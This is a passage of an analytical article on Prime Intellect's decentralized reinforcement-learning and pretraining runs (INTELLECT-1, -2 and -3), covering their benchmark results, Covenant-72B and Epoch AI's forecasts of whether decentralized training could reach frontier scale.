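min( min(*r*, δ) × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* )

The same token now contributes 4 × −0.58, or about −2.3. When *r* is above 4, the token no longer affects the update. Prime Intellect called this two-sided clipping and wrote that it made training much more stable.

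Two-sided clipping doesn't correct for the age of the answers. Each step had eight updates, so with a two-step delay, the weights that generated an answer were at least 16 updates old. But *r* compares probabilities under the new weights with those under the weights at the start of the current step, not the older weights that generated the answer. The company calculated these probabilities on its own cluster because those from the generation software were numerically unreliable. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) cautions that probabilities calculated afterward may differ from those that actually produced the text. In effect, Prime Intellect treated old answers as if the current model had written them, and its evidence that this was safe came from the 1.5-billion-parameter test.

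Training was still unstable in other ways. Gradients kept growing, though Prime Intellect slowed this by capping their overall size. In the company's preliminary experiments, the model's token choices became more random again after about 150 steps, and the model collapsed soon after. QwQ-32B, the starting model for INTELLECT-2, was less stable than a DeepSeek model of the same size, which Prime Intellect suspected was because QwQ had already been through reinforcement learning. None of these explanations involves scattered hardware, but the problems limited how long any run could usefully continue.

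### What was decentralized

Contributors did most of the computation but ran few of the system's parts:

| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Generating and grading answers | Contributors' machines |
| Updating the weights | Trusted training cluster |
| Checking answers | Trusted validators |
| Distributing weights | Trusted relay servers |
| Finding machines and assigning work | Central servers |
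| Recording ownership and contributions | Decentralized ledger |

Prime Intellect said in one place that contributors did 4.5 times as much computation as the cluster, and in another that they did about 4 times as much. Both figures put contributors' share at around 80 percent of the total. This is surprisingly high, because generating a token takes roughly one pass through the model, while training on a token takes about three times as much computation as one pass, according to Epoch AI. For a ratio of 4 to 1, contributors would have had to generate about 12 tokens for every token the cluster trained on. Discarded answers may explain this, but Prime Intellect did not break the figure down.

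Prime Intellect kept the rest central for practical reasons. If contributors had passed weights directly to one another, they would have seen each other's internet addresses and could have attacked each other's machines. Central coordination was also simpler, but the company acknowledged that it created single points of failure and planned to replace it with a peer-to-peer system.

This matters for the company's political argument about who controls AI. Whoever ran the training cluster chose the starting model, the problems and the rewards, and could have stopped the run at any time. More contributors would not have changed that, and they could not have replaced the cluster, which had to be big enough to train the whole model. INTELLECT-1 was more decentralized in this respect, because its contributors' nodes computed the weight updates. Prime Intellect suggested that future projects could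 train several models separately and merge them, possibly with DiLoCo.

The number of participants is also unclear. The technical report thanks 18 contributors by name, the same number that Clark counted at the launch. At least one of them, @jackminong, seems to be an author of the report. Epoch AI reports more than 800 nodes. Both figures can be right, since one person or company can contribute many machines, but 800 nodes would mean an average of 44 per contributor. The larger figure may also include machines that left and rejoined. The run showed that many machines could take part, but there is no sign that they had many separate owners.

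### Small gains over QwQ-32B

The model got better at its training problems, and rewards for correct answers rose significantly in both main runs. But on public benchmarks, it scored about the same as the model it started from. The table shows Prime Intellect's results for both models, followed by the scores Alibaba's Qwen team reported for QwQ-32B in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change | QwQ-32B, tested by Qwen |
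|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition math) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 | 79.5 |
| AIME25 (competition math) | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 | 69.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 | 62.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 | 65.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 | 83.9 |

AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain, 2.2 points, is less than one problem. Prime Intellect ran the tests with the default settings of the program Evalchemy. Bespoke Labs' *Measuring Reasoning with Evalchemy* explains that the program averages AIME24 scores over five attempts because they vary so much. A gain of 2.2 points is about three more correct answers out of those 150.

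Chance alone could produce a difference of that size. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine smaller models repeatedly and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. Averaging five runs would reduce that to between 2.2 and 6.7 points. A stronger model such as QwQ probably varies less, but Prime Intellect published no error bars. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that models trained with reinforcement learning often did much worse on AIME25 than on older tests, a sign of overfitting. INTELLECT-2's gain on AIME24 nearly disappears on AIME25, which fits that pattern, but the differences are too small to prove overfitting.

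The way a model is tested can change its scores more than INTELLECT-2's training did. Qwen's and Prime Intellect's scores for QwQ differ by 2.9 points on AIME24, 4.7 on AIME25 and 3.4 on LiveCodeBench, all larger than any gain in the table. Only scores from the same setup are comparable, so Qwen's scores don't show that INTELLECT-2 is worse than QwQ at math. But even Prime Intellect's own setup differed between the two models, because it added an instruction to INTELLECT-2's prompts to think for 10,000 tokens.

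Prime Intellect attributed the modest gains to the starting model. Qwen's public description of the model, *QwQ-32B*, confirms that Alibaba had already trained it with reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect wrote that this earlier training made broad improvement difficult. It expected better results from a newer base model, such as Qwen3, or from better training problems. It thought the drop on IFEval probably came from training only on math and programming.

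The explanation is plausible, but it also makes QwQ a poor choice for testing decentralized training. If the model had little room to improve, a run in a single data center might have gained just as little. Prime Intellect did not report such a run with the same model, problems and number of steps, so it is unclear whether the scattered hardware or the two-step delay hurt the results at this size. The benchmarks do show that training left QwQ's abilities largely intact, which was not guaranteed, since the company's experiments had often collapsed.

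INTELLECT-2 missed one of its goals outright, which was to let users set how long the model thinks. During training, each prompt gave a target length, and the reward fell as the answer moved away from it:

total reward = task reward − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

An answer that missed its target length by 1,000 tokens lost 0.3 from its reward, and a miss of about 3,300 tokens canceled the whole reward for being correct. In earlier experiments with models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the length penalties fell quickly. In INTELLECT-2 they fell slowly, and the model did not learn to keep to its targets before the runs ended. Prime Intellect did not know why, though it thought a heavier penalty might have helped.

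The failure also affected the plan for using mixed hardware. Prime Intellect had intended to give slower machines problems with short thinking budgets so that they would finish at the same time as faster ones, but this works only if the model keeps to its budget.

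## How the results compare with frontier models, and what the company did next

INTELLECT-1 used about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The figure comes from a standard estimate for language models, which counts six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Two of the six run the model, and the other four compute the gradient. With 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²²

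In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest decentralized pretraining runs at 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, with INTELLECT-1 at the bottom of that range. If the thousandfold compute gap to frontier models describes the runs at the top of the range, INTELLECT-1's gap was closer to 10,000-fold.

Epoch AI estimated that INTELLECT-1 would score around 98 on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks. That is similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small Alibaba programming model from about the same time. Both models took a similar amount of compute to train, which Epoch AI read as a sign that infrequent communication does only modest harm. The evidence is loose because the models differ greatly in size and training data. The gap between INTELLECT-1 and the frontier is much clearer, since OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, scores about 140 in Epoch AI's data. On this index, 7 points is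 roughly the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

INTELLECT-2 came closer to frontier models because it started from QwQ-32B. But DeepSeek updated R1 on May 28, 2025, 17 days after INTELLECT-2's release. Senghaas and colleagues later measured the new R1 at 73.4 on AIME25 and 77.5 on GPQA-Diamond, while INTELLECT-2 had scored 64.9 and 66.8 in Prime Intellect's tests. The setups differed, so these gaps are approximate. R1 was an open model, and Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by three months on average. INTELLECT-2 was therefore probably further behind the best closed models of May 2025 than it was behind R1.

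### Could decentralized training catch up?

Epoch AI was optimistic that the internet is fast enough for a frontier-scale training run, but doubted that anyone could gather the hardware.

Home connections upload at around 60 megabits per second. At that speed, machines that exchanged gradients after every step would need 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. INTELLECT-1 used only two techniques to avoid most of this traffic. Its machines took 100 local steps between exchanges and sent 8-bit numbers. Using 4-bit numbers would halve the remaining traffic, and sending only a quarter of the values would cut it by another factor of four. The same links could then support a model eight times as large. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model, so the run would use 8 × 8 = 64 times as much compute. Exchanging some parts of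 the model while training continues could double the model's size again, which would quadruple the compute.

Together these steps would allow a run 256 times the size of INTELLECT-1, or about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is only about a quarter of the size needed to close a 1,000-fold gap. Epoch AI expected further techniques to help and concluded that bandwidth was unlikely to limit decentralized training soon. It acknowledged, however, that nobody had tested many of the methods together or at scale.

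Adding machines also brings diminishing returns. With DiLoCo, going from one node to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. Epoch AI extended this to 10,000 nodes and got a factor of 6, assuming that each eightfold increase divides the compute by another 1.5 (going from one node to 10,000 takes about 4.4 such increases, and 1.5^4.4 ≈ 6). On that assumption, 10,000 nodes would achieve as much as about 1,700 fully efficient ones. That loss might still be acceptable if the hardware were cheap enough, though the estimate extrapolates a long way from eight nodes.

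Epoch AI mainly doubted that a network could attract enough hardware. Decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. The world has enough chips. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, of which even the largest data centers hold less than 2 percent. But a decentralized project could use only a fraction of the rest, and Epoch AI estimated that fraction from two existing networks.

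Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Running at that rate for 100 days would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a model like GPT-4 but not for a frontier model of 2025. The other network was Bitcoin, Prime Intellect's own example. Bitcoin's specialized machines can't train AI models, so Epoch AI looked at their value instead. It estimated that the equipment was worth $30 billion, which would pay for an AI data center drawing about a gigawatt. That data center could do a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for a frontier model at the time.

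From these comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that decentralized runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger and that their rapid growth could last three to six years. Those durations seem too long, because they match growth of fourfold a year, the rate at which decentralized runs were gaining on the frontier. The runs themselves were growing 20-fold a year. At that rate, they would become 50 times larger in 16 months and 5,000 times larger in under three years. By the time they were 5,000 times larger, the frontier would have grown about 100-fold. Even a network as valuable as Bitcoin's would match the frontier of 2025 only in late 2028. This strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

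### Clark's forecast and Covenant-72B

Clark thought decentralized training could matter even before it caught up with frontier labs. In April 2025, he wrote in *Import AI 409* that much of AI policy assumes only a few organizations can gather enough compute to train powerful systems. He argued that if models like INTELLECT-2 proved good and economically valuable, "loose federations of organizations pooling compute" could become a new kind of AI developer. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic (TAO Daily, *Anthropic Co-Founder Highlights Covenant AI as Largest Decentralized Training Network*, 2026), so these federations could compete with his own company.

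Clark also predicted a decentralized run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025. Covenant-72B, with 72 billion, falls within that range. Its developer, Covenant AI, was still training it when Epoch AI published its analysis on December 29, and Lidin and colleagues reported on the finished model in March 2026. Clark had counted the launch of INTELLECT-2 alone as confirming an earlier forecast. By that standard he was right again, but if the run had to be complete, his date was a few months too early.

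Covenant-72B is the best evidence so far that the method can work at a larger scale. Lidin and colleagues kept DiLoCo's local steps but sent much less data. Their software divided most of each pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 for its position, so a block needed 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each node kept a record of what it had left out and added it to later updates, so that small changes weren't simply lost.

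The nodes trained for 20 minutes at a time, or 30 steps, and then spent about 70 seconds communicating. That gives a utilization of 94.5 percent, compared with 83 percent for INTELLECT-1, whose model was a seventh of the size. Lidin and colleagues tested both models, and two centrally trained ones, without worked examples:

| Model | Where it trained | Tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
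| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Internet | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 (65B) | Data center | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data center | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B roughly matched centralized models of its size with less training text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison wasn't fully controlled. Covenant-72B finished pretraining on a mixture that included instructions, mathematics and code, which may have helped with exam questions. The comparison also included LLaMA-2, which dates from 2023. Clark made a similar point about Covenant-72B in his newsletter, according to the commentary *Permissionless Scaling*, which described the model as "nowhere near frontier performance."

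By the same formula as before, Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. The two reports appeared about 16 months apart, so compute grew roughly fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that decentralized pretraining was still catching up.

Unlike Prime Intellect with INTELLECT-1, Covenant AI also paid its contributors, using the Bittensor blockchain to reward useful updates. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 24.4 active at a time. Covenant AI accepted updates from no more than 20 participants in each round, so the run doesn't show how many people payment could attract. But participation was low enough that the company had to extend its training schedule to reach the planned amount of text. Each participant needed at least eight B200s, Nvidia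 data-center GPUs newer than the H100.

If decentralized networks ever trained frontier models, they would weaken any regulation that relies on finding and inspecting large data centers. Epoch AI noted that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on decentralized training staying far behind.

### INTELLECT-3 and the return to one cluster

While Covenant AI was training its model over the internet, Prime Intellect went back to centralized training. INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, has 106 billion parameters, about 12 billion of them active for any one token. Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai, and spent two months on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both ran on a cluster of 512 H200 GPUs, with 400-gigabit-per-second links between servers.

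Senghaas and colleagues did not explain in their announcement of INTELLECT-3 why they stopped using contributed hardware, but the model's size may be one reason. Its weights take up 212 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending them to contributors at INTELLECT-2's average broadcast speed would take about 48 minutes, while one step of INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning took about 25 minutes. The model also would not fit on four gaming cards, which were enough to take part in INTELLECT-2.

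Using a single cluster also let the company replace the model's weights while its machines were still generating answers. Senghaas and colleagues found that each training step took more than twice as long without this technique. Decentralized training might still have been possible, because they accepted answers generated with weights up to eight versions old, but it would probably have been slower.

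INTELLECT-3 beat Z.ai's own finished version of the same base model on all six benchmarks in the report, scoring 88.0 against 82.0 on AIME25 and 74.4 against 73.3 on GPQA-Diamond. INTELLECT-2 had barely improved on QwQ. But INTELLECT-3 began with a base model that had more room to improve, and before reinforcement learning it trained on a large collection of reasoning examples, many of them written by DeepSeek's R1. Because of these differences, the contrast between the two results is not evidence for centralized training.

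The earlier decentralized work still influenced INTELLECT-3. Prime Intellect had adopted asynchronous training for INTELLECT-2 to hide internet delays, and in INTELLECT-3 it used the same method to keep GPUs from sitting idle while the longest answers finished. INTELLECT-3's programming problems also drew heavily on SYNTHETIC-2, a dataset that Prime Intellect had produced on decentralized machines. Even so, INTELLECT-2 appears to be the last model the company trained in a decentralized way. The release after INTELLECT-3, called INTELLECT-3.1, was the same model with further reinforcement learning, according to FriendliAI's *INTELLECT 3.1*.

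### A cloud company

By July 2026, Prime Intellect had a large business selling AI infrastructure. It reported more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue in *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*. Axios (2026) reported that the company raised $130 million that month at a valuation of $1 billion. Radical Ventures led the round, and the investment arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell joined.

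Customers can still rent GPUs through Prime Intellect's marketplace. They can also use Lab, a managed training service that became generally available in May 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. A typical customer adapts an existing open model to its own work and then runs it on the company's service, which offers capacity from more than 50 data centers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026).

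The company also moved into agents. It launched Prime Agent, a coding agent, in August 2026, and by October people had downloaded it more than 300,000 times. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) described how the company used more than 2,000 agents to rewrite the program in two weeks. The agents ran on GLM-5.3, not an INTELLECT model. The same month, Palazzolo reported in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* that the company was buying a startup to help it run models faster. A "neocloud" is a newer cloud company that specializes in AI computing.

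Prime Intellect still objected to a handful of labs controlling frontier AI, but it now proposed a different solution. In 2024 it had wanted people to pool their hardware and own the resulting models together. In its 2026 funding announcement, it argued that reinforcement learning lets each company train and own a model for its own needs. Its main example was Ramp, a corporate card provider, which had trained a 35-billion-parameter model that beat Anthropic's Claude Opus at searching spreadsheets. However, beating a frontier model at one task is much easier than matching it at every task.

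Prime Intellect did not mention decentralized training or the protocol for shared ownership in the announcement. It promised "ever-larger compute clusters" and said it was still racing the closed labs to build superintelligence in the open. Its cloud business retains part of the technical idea. Intel Capital, one of its investors, says the company's system can gather idle capacity from data centers around the world and use it for reinforcement learning. In this arrangement, though, data centers sell computing time and customers own the models.

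### How open models approached the frontier

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have come within months of the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka cautioned that closed labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

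Each of these open models came from a single company. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving its earlier Kimi K3 much more reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) put its size at 3 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights alone would take 6 terabytes, about nine times the GPU memory of an INTELLECT-1 node. INTELLECT-1's method requires every node to hold a full copy of the model, so it could not have trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on the servers that contributors provided.
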